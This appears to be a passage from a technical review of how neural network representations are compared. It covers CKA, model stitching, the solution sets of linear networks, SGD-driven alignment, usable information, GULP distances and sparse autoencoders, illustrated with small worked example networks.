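Stitching compares trained networks. We can instead choose the weights ourselves to see how much features can differ in principle when function is the same, and the reverse. Suppose three networks take the same two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 1 or −1. Network A has a single hidden unit, equal to x₁, and outputs its value. Network B has two hidden units, equal to x₁ and 10x₂, and gives them output weights of 1 and 0, so it also outputs x₁. Network C has the same hidden units as B but gives them output weights of 0 and 0.1, so it outputs x₂.

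| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden unit of A | Hidden units of B and C | Output of A and B | Output of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 10 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1, −10 | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1, 10 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1, −10 | −1 | −1 |

A and B have the same outputs on all four inputs, but the CKA between their hidden layers is 0.01. The unit 10x₂ has 100 times the variance of x₁, so it almost completely determines which inputs look similar in B's hidden layer. A's hidden layer doesn't contain x₂. B and C show the reverse. Their hidden activations are identical, so any measure of agreement in values gives them a perfect score, and a probe could extract the same information from both. But their outputs agree on only two of the four inputs, which is the agreement expected by chance.

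The example also works when B needs both of its hidden units. As it stands, we could delete 10x₂ without changing the output. Suppose instead that the hidden units are x₁ + 10x₂ and 10x₂, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is still x₁, but deleting either unit would change it, and the CKA with A is even lower, at 0.005.

### All the solutions to one task

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom of this kind exists in two-layer linear networks, which have a hidden layer but no ReLU:

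h = W₁x,  ŷ = W₂h

The output is W₂W₁x, so the network can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, but infinitely many pairs of W₁ and W₂ have the same product. A pair is a solution if it makes the mean squared error on the training data as small as possible, which requires

W₂W₁Σₓₓ = Σᵧₓ

where Σₓₓ is the average of xxᵀ over the training examples and Σᵧₓ is the average of yxᵀ, with y as the target. The analysis needs a hidden layer at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower. It makes no assumptions about the data or about how anyone found the weights.

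For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ gives another solution, but this does not produce every solution. No invertible matrix can map A's hidden activations, which vary along a line, onto B's, which fill a plane. So although A and B have the same outputs, their features also fail Chen, Zhou and Yan's definition of equivalence.

Braun and colleagues describe the remaining solutions by dividing the directions in input space into three groups. Relevant directions, like x₁, affect the best answer. Irrelevant directions, like x₂, vary in the training data but don't affect the best answer. Unobserved directions, such as a pixel that is black in every training image, never occur in training. W₁ has to keep the relevant directions distinct, and it can add the other directions in almost any amount, as long as W₂ can cancel the irrelevant ones. In the network with hidden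 units x₁ + 10x₂ and 10x₂, W₂ cancels x₂ by subtracting the second unit from the first. A network with x₁ + 10x₂ as its only hidden unit would not be a solution, because W₂ would have no second unit to subtract.

Braun and colleagues distinguish four overlapping regions within this set, according to what else the weights minimize. Let H be the table of hidden activations, with one row per training input. Then HHᵀ is the table of similarities between inputs, which linear CKA compares after centring.

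| Region | What the weights minimize besides the error | Do the training data fix HHᵀ? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Yes |

The general region contains all the others. A least-squares solution also gives no response to input directions that never occurred in training, but its hidden layer is no more constrained than a general solution's. Network B is a least-squares solution. Network A is a minimum weight-norm solution because both of its weights are 1 and no two numbers with a product of 1 have a smaller sum of squares.

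Braun and colleagues call a representation *task-agnostic* if its similarity table depends on the choice of input weights, and *task-specific* if the training data alone determine the table. For the two task-specific regions, we can write their results as

minimum representation-norm: HHᵀ = (ŶŶᵀ)^½

minimum weight-norm: HHᵀ = X(WᵀW)^½Xᵀ

where X and Ŷ hold the inputs and the network's outputs, one row per example, W is the product W₂W₁, and M^½ is the matrix that gives M when multiplied by itself. In a minimum representation-norm solution, the similarities between outputs determine the similarities in the hidden layer. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities between the inputs matter too. Neither condition fixes the individual units, because we can rotate or reflect the hidden layer without changing the table. Two such networks can have a CKA of 1 and still contain no units that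 match.

They illustrated the regions with a task in which a network learns facts about 16 items, for example that a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable. The input for each item was a random list of numbers, and the targets gave its place in a tree of categories. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the tree had more similar hidden-layer activations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, similarities in the hidden layer reflected both the tree and chance similarities between the random inputs. In the least-squares region, they found weights that made the hidden activations form a picture of an elephant while the network still solved the task.

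### Prediction and similarity analysis

Braun and colleagues tested how these freedoms affect standard comparisons by taking random walks through the regions, changing the weights in small steps that kept each network solving its task. The networks had six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs, and learned four random training examples. At each step, they compared hidden layers between networks that solved the same task and between networks that solved different tasks.

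They first fitted a linear regression to predict one hidden layer from the other. The fit was slightly better on average for networks with the same function, but it depended mainly on which regions the networks came from. For networks with different functions, the fit was best when the predicting network was a least-squares solution and worst when it was a minimum weight-norm solution. For networks with the same function, predicting a task-agnostic layer from a task-specific one gave the worst fit. Likewise, in the small example, B's hidden layer predicts A's perfectly, but A's can predict only one of B's two units.

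The effect is this large partly because the data set is tiny. A layer that keeps all four training inputs linearly independent can fit any list of four values, which is the problem Kornblith and colleagues raised for layers with at least as many units as inputs. A larger data set would make prediction harder but would not remove the asymmetry, because a layer that has discarded x₂ cannot predict one that has kept it.

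The second comparison was representational similarity analysis, which correlates the distances between inputs in one layer with those in the other. If either network was task-agnostic, the correlation rose and fell unpredictably during the walk, whether or not the functions were the same. Between task-specific networks it stayed constant. But a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network did not match perfectly even when they had the same function. Similarity analysis is therefore a reliable guide to function only if we already know that the networks' similarity tables are fixed in the same way.

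The walks are also relevant to representational drift in neuroscience, in which an animal's neural responses to a stimulus change over time although its behaviour remains stable. Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on a network's hidden layer at the start of a walk. As the hidden activations changed, the network's output weights adjusted to keep its output the same, but the decoder stayed fixed and its error soon grew.

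### Which kinds of robustness restrict the features?

If so many solutions are available, something must explain why networks end up with similar features. This may be because task-specific features help a network generalize. In a linear network they cannot, because its output for a new input depends only on the product W₂W₁. Braun and colleagues derive all the solutions with the smallest possible error on a second data set and find that minimizing this error places no restrictions on the hidden layer beyond those the original task imposes.

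This result concerns networks with fixed weights. If we retrained only the output weights to produce x₂, B could learn the new task but A could not. Features may therefore affect what a network can learn next even when they don't affect its test error.

Noise in the inputs gives a similar result. If we add independent noise of variance σ² to each input, the expected loss is

c + (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖²

where c doesn't depend on the noise. Least-squares solutions minimize this, and their hidden layers can be task-agnostic. A and B are equally robust to input noise because they compute the same function.

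Noise in the weights is different. If every weight receives independent noise of variance σ², the squared error on an input x grows on average by

σ²(o‖h‖² + ‖x‖²‖W₂‖²)

where o is the number of outputs. There is a further term in σ⁴, which is the same for all networks with the same layer widths. The formula contains ‖h‖² because the activations multiply any error in the output weights. In B, the output weight for 10x₂ should be zero. If noise changes it to 0.1, the output moves by 1, which is as large as the correct answer. Leaving out the σ⁴ term, the expected increase is 3σ² for A and 103σ² for B.

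Braun and colleagues scale the two noise variances so that the increase is proportional to ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², and conclude that only minimum representation-norm solutions are optimally robust. Optimal robustness to parameter noise therefore determines the hidden activations up to rotation and reflection. The theorem covers only exact optima, but nearly optimal networks should often have similar activations too. If B's unit were 0.1x₂ instead of 10x₂, the increase would be 3.01σ² and the CKA between A and B would be above 0.999, because small irrelevant activations hardly affect either measure, while large ones affect both strongly.

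### Elephants in a ReLU network

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for networks with ReLUs, so Braun and colleagues tested whether these networks have similar freedom. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST's handwritten digits, starting from small weights, which tends to produce task-specific features. They then took the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, a table of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, and adjusted the network until the table resembled a picture of two elephants. A constraint kept the predicted class of every image in the training set the same.

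This preserves less than the network's full function. The scores behind each predicted class could change, and the constraint did not cover images outside the training set. A separate test was stricter. The researchers changed the trained network in ways that leave its output exactly the same, and again obtained a similarity table that did not reflect the task. They used four kinds of change:

- rescaling a unit's incoming weights and compensating in its outgoing weights
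- adding units with random incoming weights and no outgoing weights, like 10x₂ in network B
- duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights
- adding input weights for directions that are absent from the training data.

The last of these guarantees the same output only for inputs without those directions.

In eight networks trained from different random starts, noise largely had the effects that the linear theory predicts. Input noise harmed only the networks with added weights for unobserved directions. Parameter noise harmed the rescaled networks and those with extra units more than the originals, although duplicated units were less sensitive because their errors partly averaged out. With almost no noise, none of the changes increased the test error.

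The elephant example shows that a working classifier can have absurd hidden activations, but producing them required a special optimization procedure. Braun and colleagues state that their analysis ignores how training would reach a particular solution. In principle, ordinary networks could all end up in the task-specific regions, in which case networks with similar functions would also have similar features.

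### Does training find the aligned solutions?

Whether linear networks with the same function also share features depends on how they are trained. Under gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ never changes. A network that starts with much larger weights in one layer keeps that imbalance, so two networks with different starting weights can end up with different similarity tables. If the weights start close to zero, the difference stays close to zero, and training ends near the region of minimum weight norm.

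Practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes larger steps and bases each one on a few examples. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the learning rate and to the average squared gradient. The gradient measures how much the loss would change with each weight. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, show that the penalty can select solutions with aligned features over others with the same loss.

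Network B illustrates why. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that even the best network has some error on each example. The gradient for an output weight is proportional to that error times the activation the weight multiplies. The activation of the unused unit is always 10 or −10, so its output weight has ten times the gradient of the useful one, and B incurs a larger penalty than A. If the label noise is independent of the input and equally strong in every output, and we use one example per step, the penalty for a two-layer linear network is proportional to

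o‖h‖² + ‖x‖²‖W₂‖²

averaged over the inputs if they differ in length. This is the same expression as for parameter noise. Both effects therefore favour the same solutions.

The theorem covers pairs of deep linear networks with different widths and depths, whose inputs may be different invertible transformations of the same data. If both networks minimize the loss with the added penalty, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other up to a rotation and an overall scale. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, stress that almost all minima of the ordinary loss lack this property.

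They also list conditions that break the alignment. Two of these follow from the formulas for the task-specific regions. The formula for minimum representation-norm solutions contains the outputs but not the inputs, so transforming the inputs leaves the similarity table unchanged, while transforming the labels generally alters it. The formula for minimum weight-norm solutions does contain the inputs, so weight decay leads to different features in networks that receive different versions of the input.

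Ziyin and Chuang describe the minimizers of an approximate loss and do not prove that SGD reaches them. Their argument also holds only if prediction errors remain at the end of training and do not depend on the input. If a network fits every example exactly, all the gradients are zero, so the penalty is the same for all such solutions.

Ziyin and colleagues found that two six-layer networks trained on differently transformed MNIST images became aligned at every pair of layers, whether the networks were linear or used tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function. Two vision transformers trained on ImageNet aligned only partially. In the theory, all layers look alike because the intermediate ones do little more than rotate their input. Ordinary image classifiers are different, since Kornblith and colleagues could tell their layers apart using CKA.

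Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether continued training removes differences in features. Pairs of small convolutional networks started from identical weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy with a gap of no more than 0.2 percentage points. At that point, CKA, a measure of feature similarity, averaged 0.86 over two layers. In a longer run with five pairs, it was 0.85 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.81 after 50,000.

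With 500 labelled examples per class, new linear classifiers trained on the two hidden layers had accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, so the difference was not due to one network having lost information about the digits. The difference also appeared when one of the early tasks used upright digits and the other used rotated ones, so it did not depend on learning different digits first.

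These results count against the idea that SGD quickly erases a network's history, but they are weaker evidence that networks with the same function keep different features. After 10,000 updates, the paired networks had similar accuracy but different outputs. They disagreed on 2.7% of the images, although each misclassified only about 1.5%, so they must have made largely different mistakes. Their features were also fairly similar, with a CKA of 0.86. To attribute the remaining difference to task order, we would need to know how much two networks differ when they learn the tasks in the same order but see the examples in a different sequence.

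A different search method can lead to larger differences. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks trained with SGD to generate a single image with networks from an open-ended evolutionary search that produced the same image. The SGD networks were much more disorderly internally. This is close to a real example of A and B, with the same outputs and different features, although generating one image is a very narrow task.

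### Hard tasks and small networks

A harder task may have fewer solutions. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalize this idea for networks with ReLUs or a smooth relative of the ReLU. They prove that if affine maps relate two networks at two adjacent layers, the units used for the task in the earlier layer must match one to one, apart from scale. A ReLU unit counts as used if its pre-activation is positive on some inputs and negative on others, and its outgoing weights are not all zero.

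The proof relies on the kink in the ReLU at zero. As the input changes, each unit that the next layer uses produces a bend in that layer's response, and an affine map cannot remove or create a bend. The bends in the two networks must therefore occur at the same places, which prevents the units from rotating freely. Hidden layers in linear networks can rotate because linear units have no kink.

At least m/d of a layer's units must match, where d is the layer's width and m is the fewest units a network of that design can use to solve the task. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 80, at least 80% must match. If the task requires only 10, the guarantee drops to 10%. Another theorem assumes agreement only at the last layer and derives agreement at the earlier layers, for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

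Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable. The theorems support this only to the extent that the networks are close to minimal. Braun and colleagues used 1,024 hidden units for MNIST, and Chen, Zhou and Yan merged many units in their CIFAR-10 classifiers with little loss of accuracy. Networks like these can hold many features that the task doesn't require.

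Recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step, can learn the same task with either similar or different internal solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes neuroscience tasks on which separately trained networks converge on effectively the same minimal solution. On one decision task, a large population of networks covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with brain recordings. But *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and loss. Across training runs, the units for one rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others, while the relations among the units for three other rhythms varied. The paper suggests that the task constrained some parts of the solution more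 than others.

Even when networks converge, they may not use the features they share. *Representation biases* (2025) offers two explanations for the similarity that researchers often observe. Efficient computation, the required behaviour or the dynamics of learning may restrict which representations a network can reach. Alternatively, the easiest features may dominate every network's activations, whether or not they matter to the output. We can reproduce the second case by removing x₁ from network C, so that its only hidden unit is 10x₂. Its CKA with B is above 0.999, but almost all of that similarity comes from x₂, which B does not use to compute its output.

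## When does agreement in values guarantee agreement in function?

Networks B and C have identical hidden activations but different outputs, so agreement in values does not guarantee the same outputs. It can still guarantee the same task information, meaning that a reader could learn as much about a task from one layer as from the other. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove this in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* and work out how the guarantee depends on the task and the reader.

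### Information that a reader can use

The standard measure of information is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. It does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but in practice they may be useless.

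Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a predictive family V, the set of readers we allow. A reader f takes a representation Z and assigns a probability to each possible answer Y. Its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. Let H_V(Y | Z) be the smallest loss that any reader in V can reach or approach, and H_V(Y | ∅) the smallest loss without seeing Z. The usable information is the difference:

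I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

The family V must include readers that ignore Z, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains.

The network for |x₁ − x₂| shows the difference between mutual information and usable information. If its inputs are zeros and ones, with all four combinations equally likely, its output is their "exclusive or", which carries one bit of information. A linear classifier that sees only x₁ and x₂ can get three of the four cases right, but its average loss is never below the one bit it would get by always giving each answer a probability of one half. The inputs therefore contain no information about the answer that a linear classifier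 can use. It can get the whole bit from the hidden layer, because the answer is the sum of that layer's two units. But the hidden layer has less mutual information with the input than the input has with itself, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same activations. Processing can never increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information, which is much of what a classifier's early layers do.

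### From the input to every task

Almudévar and Ortega begin with unlimited readers. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the representations in two layers, and let I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) be the information that Z₂ adds about Y for someone who already knows Z₁. They call the layers *functionally similar* for the task Y if neither adds anything to the other:

I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

The layers are *representationally similar* if the same holds with the input X in place of Y. Both conditions are exact, despite the word "similar".

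Representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task that can be computed from the input. Suppose that Z₂ adds no information about the photograph once we know Z₁, and that the label is a function of the photograph, Y = f(X). Any new information about the label would also be new information about the photograph, because learning the label rules out every photograph with a different label. So Z₂ adds no information about the label either. Exchanging Z₁ and Z₂ gives the other half of the condition. The argument holds for any function f, so the label could be the species, the sex or the colour of the sky.

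Functional similarity does not guarantee representational similarity, because a task may need only a small part of the information in the input. In a collection of bird photographs where each species has its own outline and its own colours, a layer that encodes only shape and a layer that encodes only colour both determine the species, so they are functionally similar for identifying species. But each layer contains information about the photograph that the other lacks, so they are not representationally similar.

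The same reasoning applies between tasks. If neither layer adds anything about a bird's species, neither adds anything about its family, because the species determines the family. Almudévar and Ortega call identifying the family a "coarser" task because its labels can be computed from those of a finer task, identifying the species. Reconstructing the input is the finest task, so representational similarity is a special case of functional similarity. Similarity on one task doesn't necessarily carry over to an easier one. Telling males from females involves only two classes, but the species doesn't determine the sex, so the plumage layer can still add something about it.

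These definitions are of little use for comparing real networks if readers are unlimited. If a layer gives every photograph in a collection different activations, an unlimited reader could identify each photograph from them, and a second layer could add no information. Any two such layers are therefore representationally similar, even if one belongs to an untrained network. The 2023 version of Chen, Zhou and Yan's definition had the same weakness because it allowed any invertible map.

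### Whose reading counts?

B and C are functionally similar under Almudévar and Ortega's new definition. Their hidden layers are identical, so neither layer has information about x₁, x₂ or any other task that the other lacks. Their outputs differ because B's output weights select x₁ and C's select x₂.

Braun and colleagues' proof that networks can share representations without sharing a function does not conflict with Almudévar and Ortega's theorem. The proof is about what each network's own downstream layers compute, whereas the theorem is about what "perfect" downstream layers could extract by using all the available information. Almudévar and Ortega state that their definition requires the predictions of these perfect layers to match, but not the networks' actual predictions.

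If neither layer adds anything to the other about a task, the probability of each answer is the same whether we know Z₁, Z₂ or both. Two networks must then give the same outputs if their downstream layers both compute these probabilities for the same task. B and C don't meet this condition because their output layers are for different tasks. The condition is more plausible for two classifiers trained on the same labels, but it holds exactly only if both extract all the information their layers contain about those labels.

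### Limited readers and near matches

For limited readers, Almudévar and Ortega require a map ψ in the family V that turns Z₁ into Z₂ without error, and an inverse in V that turns Z₂ back into Z₁. Let h₂ be any reader of Z₂. For every input,

h₂(ψ(Z₁)) = h₂(Z₂)

so applying ψ and then h₂ to the first layer gives exactly the same answers as applying h₂ to the second. This helps only if "ψ, then h₂" is itself an allowed reader, which is why they require V to be closed under composition. Linear readers meet this requirement, because a linear map followed by a linear map is linear. Readers that can look at only one unit do not. If we rotate the layer with units x₁ and x₂ by 45 degrees, no single unit gives x₁ any more, although the two layers agree perfectly under rotation. Agreement in values therefore guarantees the same usable information only if the readers can undo the permitted transformation.

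Since real layers never match without error, Almudévar and Ortega turn the condition into a score:

S(Z₁ → Z₂) = 1 − [smallest average of ‖Z₂ − ψ(Z₁)‖²] / [variance of Z₂]

The minimum is over the maps ψ in V. The expression gives the share of Z₂'s variance that Z₁ can predict, and the final score is the lower of this share and the share of Z₁'s variance that Z₂ can predict. If readers may use any affine map, B's hidden layer predicts A's perfectly, but A's hidden layer predicts only 1/101 of the variance in B's, so their score is 0.01. CKA also gave 0.01, although A and B have the same outputs.

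A high score below 1 guarantees nothing about a particular task. If we delete x₁ from B's hidden layer and keep 10x₂, the reduced layer still predicts 100/101 of the original layer's variance, for a score of 0.99. But it contains no information about x₁, the only thing B outputs. To rule this out, we would need a separate bound on how much a task depends on low-variance directions.

### Replacing a layer and adding to it

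Almudévar and Ortega also connect functional similarity to stitching. They argue that layer A makes layer B redundant for a task if and only if we can stitch A into B's network without increasing the loss. This assumes that the layers after B are the best possible and that the stitching map can be of any complexity. Functional similarity therefore requires stitching to succeed in both directions.

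A layer is itself a perfect stitching map from its input to its output, but no map can recover from the output what the layer discarded. Suppose one network's layer identifies a bird's species and another's identifies only its family, with five equally common species per family. The second network can name the species correctly 20% of the time. Stitching the first network's layer into the second network does not lower that accuracy, so this test alone suggests that the two layers match. Stitching the second network's layer into the first network lowers accuracy from 100% to 20%. Almudévar and Ortega's practical score divides the stitched network's accuracy by the receiving network's own accuracy in each direction and keeps the lower ratio, which is 0.2 here.

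Their equivalence holds in only one direction. If one layer makes another redundant, a perfect stitch exists, so a stitch that fails even with an unlimited map rules out functional similarity. But success in both directions doesn't establish functional similarity, because the proof assumes that equal loss means equal information. Suppose half the birds are male, and each of two layers holds a single number that gives the sex correctly for 90% of birds, with independent errors. Either number can replace the other without any loss of accuracy, but both together give more information about the sex than either alone. They agree for 82% of birds, and when they agree they are right 98.8% of the time. Each layer adds about 0.21 bits to the other, so the two are not functionally similar by the original definition.

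An older theorem by Blackwell separates these relations. *Partial information decomposition* (2024) explains that one source is at least as good as another for every decision about Y exactly when randomly processing the first can reproduce the second's statistical relation to Y. The two layers in the example have the same relation to the bird's sex, so they are equally good for every such decision, even though each adds something to the other. Stitching tests whether one layer can replace another, which is closer to Blackwell's relation than to redundancy. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) notes that such results assume access to every decision rule, which is the same idealization as an unlimited reader.

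The version for limited readers avoids the error by narrowing the question. Almudévar and Ortega let V contain only the receiver's downstream layers, applied either to the receiver's own activations or, through a stitching map, to the sender's. The usable information that the receiver's layer adds is then

max(0, best loss of the joined network − loss of the receiver)

No reader in this family can combine the two layers, so the result is zero whenever the sender does at least as well by itself. The two layers that give a bird's sex would pass in both directions. This formula defines the stitching penalty precisely when we measure it as a difference in loss.

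### Evidence from 58 image classifiers

Almudévar and Ortega tested these relations on 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures. Five fully connected and six convolutional architectures each supplied a classifier for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and three pretrained ResNets covered ImageNet. They made 12,459 comparisons between layers, always within the same dataset. We can tell from the number of layers in each network that this total counts every pair in both directions and includes each layer paired with itself. That leaves 6,053 pairs of different layers, which is still a large sample.

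As the theory predicts, the chance of a successful stitch approached certainty as the score S approached 1. A stitch counted as successful if the joined network kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy. This held for all three families of maps: rotations and reflections, those combined with uniform scaling, and all affine maps. Stitching also often succeeded when S was low, so agreement in values was sufficient for success in practice but not necessary. In many pairs, stitching worked much better in one direction than in the other.

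They also compared S with three standard measures, using the family of rotations and reflections with an overall change of scale. CKA correlated closely with S (R² = 0.937), as did representational similarity analysis (R² = 0.912), but SVCCA correlated less well (R² = 0.650). These figures come only from the fully connected networks, which account for 2,205 of the comparisons. Almudévar and Ortega attribute SVCCA's weaker result to the directions it discards. Another likely reason is that SVCCA doesn't depend on how far the remaining directions are stretched, whereas this version of S does. Their own hypothesis pairs each measure with the maps that leave it unchanged, so a broader family would have been a fairer comparison for SVCCA. They describe the standard measures as proxies for usable information because the theory doesn't require the correlations to be this high.

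CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses, so Almudévar and Ortega could also test a coarser task. They kept the networks they had trained on the 100 classes and fitted new linear classifiers for the superclasses, so only the task changed. Stitched networks almost always kept a larger share of the receiver's accuracy on the superclasses than on the 100 classes. Rare exceptions occurred among the most similar pairs, and the researchers attribute these exceptions to noise in training.

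Some of these exceptions could be real. The proof for limited readers assumes that two networks with the same loss on the fine task also have the same loss on the coarse one, which isn't always true. Suppose a receiver names 70% of images correctly and nearly always confuses classes within a superclass, so its accuracy on superclasses is 95%. A joined network could also name 70% correctly but confuse classes from different superclasses, so that its accuracy on superclasses is only 80%. It would keep all of the receiver's accuracy on the fine task but 84% of it on the coarse one. The theorem for unlimited readers is unaffected, because it assumes that neither layer adds information, which is a stronger condition than equal loss.

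All the networks were supervised image classifiers, and none was a transformer. Almudévar and Ortega compared convolutional networks only with other convolutional designs, and fully connected networks only with other fully connected designs. Judging by the number of networks, they used only one per architecture and dataset, so no two networks differed only in their random initialization, the case most earlier studies examined.

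### Averaging over tasks

Scores such as CKA also have a direct interpretation in terms of what a linear reader can predict. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, start with a list **t** of N target numbers, one for each input. A linear reader predicts the targets as X**w**, a weighted sum of the units in layer X, choosing the weights **w** to maximize

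(1/N)·**t**ᵀX**w** − ½·**w**ᵀG**w**

The first term rewards predictions that rise and fall with the targets. The matrix G determines how heavily the reader's weights are penalized. A second reader predicts the same targets from layer Y, and the product of the two readers' predictions, summed over inputs, measures how well they agree on that task.

Harvey and colleagues then average this agreement over random targets with equal variance and no correlation between inputs, and divide by the average size of the two predictions. If the only penalty is on the size of the weights, so that G is a multiple of the identity matrix, the result is exactly linear CKA. If G is the layer's covariance matrix, the readers are fitted by ordinary least squares, and the result for layers of equal width is the average squared canonical correlation.

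The choice of penalty greatly changes the measured agreement between networks A and B. For the target x₁ + x₂, a CKA reader of B's hidden layer predicts x₁ + 100x₂, up to a common factor, because a unit with large activations contributes a lot even with a small weight. A reader of A's layer can predict only x₁. Averaged over all targets, the agreement between the two networks' CKA readers is the CKA of 0.01. Least-squares readers correct for the size of the units' activations, so B's reader predicts x₁ + x₂, and the average agreement between A and B rises to 0.71. For the target x₁, A's and B's readers agree perfectly under either penalty.

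CKA thus averages over tasks, very few of which anyone would set. A random target is no more likely to assign similar values to two photographs of herons than to photographs of a heron and a gull. The average can therefore be low even when two layers agree on every biologically meaningful label, or high when they disagree on the one label we care about. Harvey and colleagues suggest using a fixed set of relevant targets instead. Their framework also identifies the targets on which two layers agree most and least, using the eigenvalues of a single matrix.

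They also relate the Procrustes distance to average disagreement. Rescale the layers according to the readers' costs and give both the same total variance of 1. Let P be their Procrustes distance, and let D² be the average squared difference between the readers' predictions, summed over inputs. Then

P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

where R is the participation ratio, roughly the number of dimensions over which the layers' similarity tables differ. If P is small, D must be small too. The reverse holds only if R is also small. With P = 1 and R = 100, for example, D² is at most 0.03, so readers can nearly agree on average even when no rotation brings the layers close together.

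### The worst task

An average can hide a task on which two layers disagree completely. The GULP distance, which Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, introduced, therefore uses the target on which the readers disagree most. The readers use ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared size of the weights. If φ(x) and ψ(x) are the two layers' activations, centred and scaled to the same overall size, and β and γ are the readers' weights for a target η, the distance is

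d_λ = max over η of √(average of (β·φ(x) − γ·ψ(x))²)

where the average square of η is at most 1. If d_λ is 0.1, the two readers' root-mean-square errors differ by at most 0.1 for any such target. For positive λ, the distance is zero only if a rotation or reflection turns one layer into the other. With λ at zero, any invertible linear map is enough, as in canonical correlation analysis.

The formula that Boix-Adserà and colleagues use to compute the distance doesn't quite match this definition, which requires one target for all inputs. Their proof chooses the worst target separately for each input. The formula adds up the squared disagreements over a complete set of uncorrelated targets, which corresponds to Harvey and colleagues' average. For two layers of one unit each, x₁ and x₂, with λ close to zero, the worst disagreement on any target is 1, but the formula gives √2. The formula never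 gives less than the true worst case, so a small value still guarantees close predictions on every target. But a large value may come from many small disagreements, so it doesn't show that the layers differ much on any one task.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the GULP distance on 37 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They assigned a random number to each of 5,000 images, fitted a ridge regression to predict these numbers from each network's representation, and compared the regressions' predictions on 3,000 other images. At each λ, GULP with the same λ was better than CKA, canonical correlation or PWCCA at ranking pairs of networks by how much their predictions differed. They designed GULP for this kind of task, and in preliminary tests with logistic regression, which predicts classes instead of numbers, it no longer predicted how the readers would perform. As with usable information, the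 guarantee covers only the readers for which we compute the measure.

*Uniform Kernel Prober* (Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur, 2025) uses kernel ridge regression to extend the distance to some non-linear readers. These readers base their predictions on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two sets of activations are, so the choice of kernel determines which readers are included. The paper proves that the distance is zero exactly when the kernel gives each pair of inputs the same score in both layers. With a Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the straight-line distance between activations, each pair of inputs must therefore be as far apart in one layer as in the other.

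## How should single features be matched across language models?

A similarity score for two whole layers can be close to 1 without showing which feature of one network corresponds to which feature of the other. Someone who has found a feature for Arabic script in one language model and wants to find it in another needs to match single features. These are usually entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, in which case the result depends on the dictionaries as well as the models.

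### How a sparse autoencoder finds its entries

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a very small language model, a transformer with one layer of 512 ReLU units after its attention step, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of this layer's activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries.

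An autoencoder has two halves. From the activations **a**, the encoder computes a coefficient for each entry i:

zᵢ = max(0, **e**ᵢ·(**a** − **b**) + cᵢ)

The decoder adds up the entries' directions **u**ᵢ, each multiplied by its coefficient, and a constant offset **b** to produce the reconstruction **â**. The encoder vector **e**ᵢ and the constant cᵢ determine when an entry is active. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

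‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, keeps most coefficients at zero. It is necessary because a dictionary with more entries than units can represent the same activations in infinitely many ways. It also gives some axes a lower penalty than others. If a layer's activations are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), entries along the units need one coefficient of 1 for each activation, but entries rotated by 45 degrees need two coefficients of size 0.71, or 1.41 in total. Rotating the entries therefore changes the penalty, which is why one can hope to match single entries. Training usually fixes the length of each **u**ᵢ at 1, which prevents rescaling, so only the order of the entries remains arbitrary.

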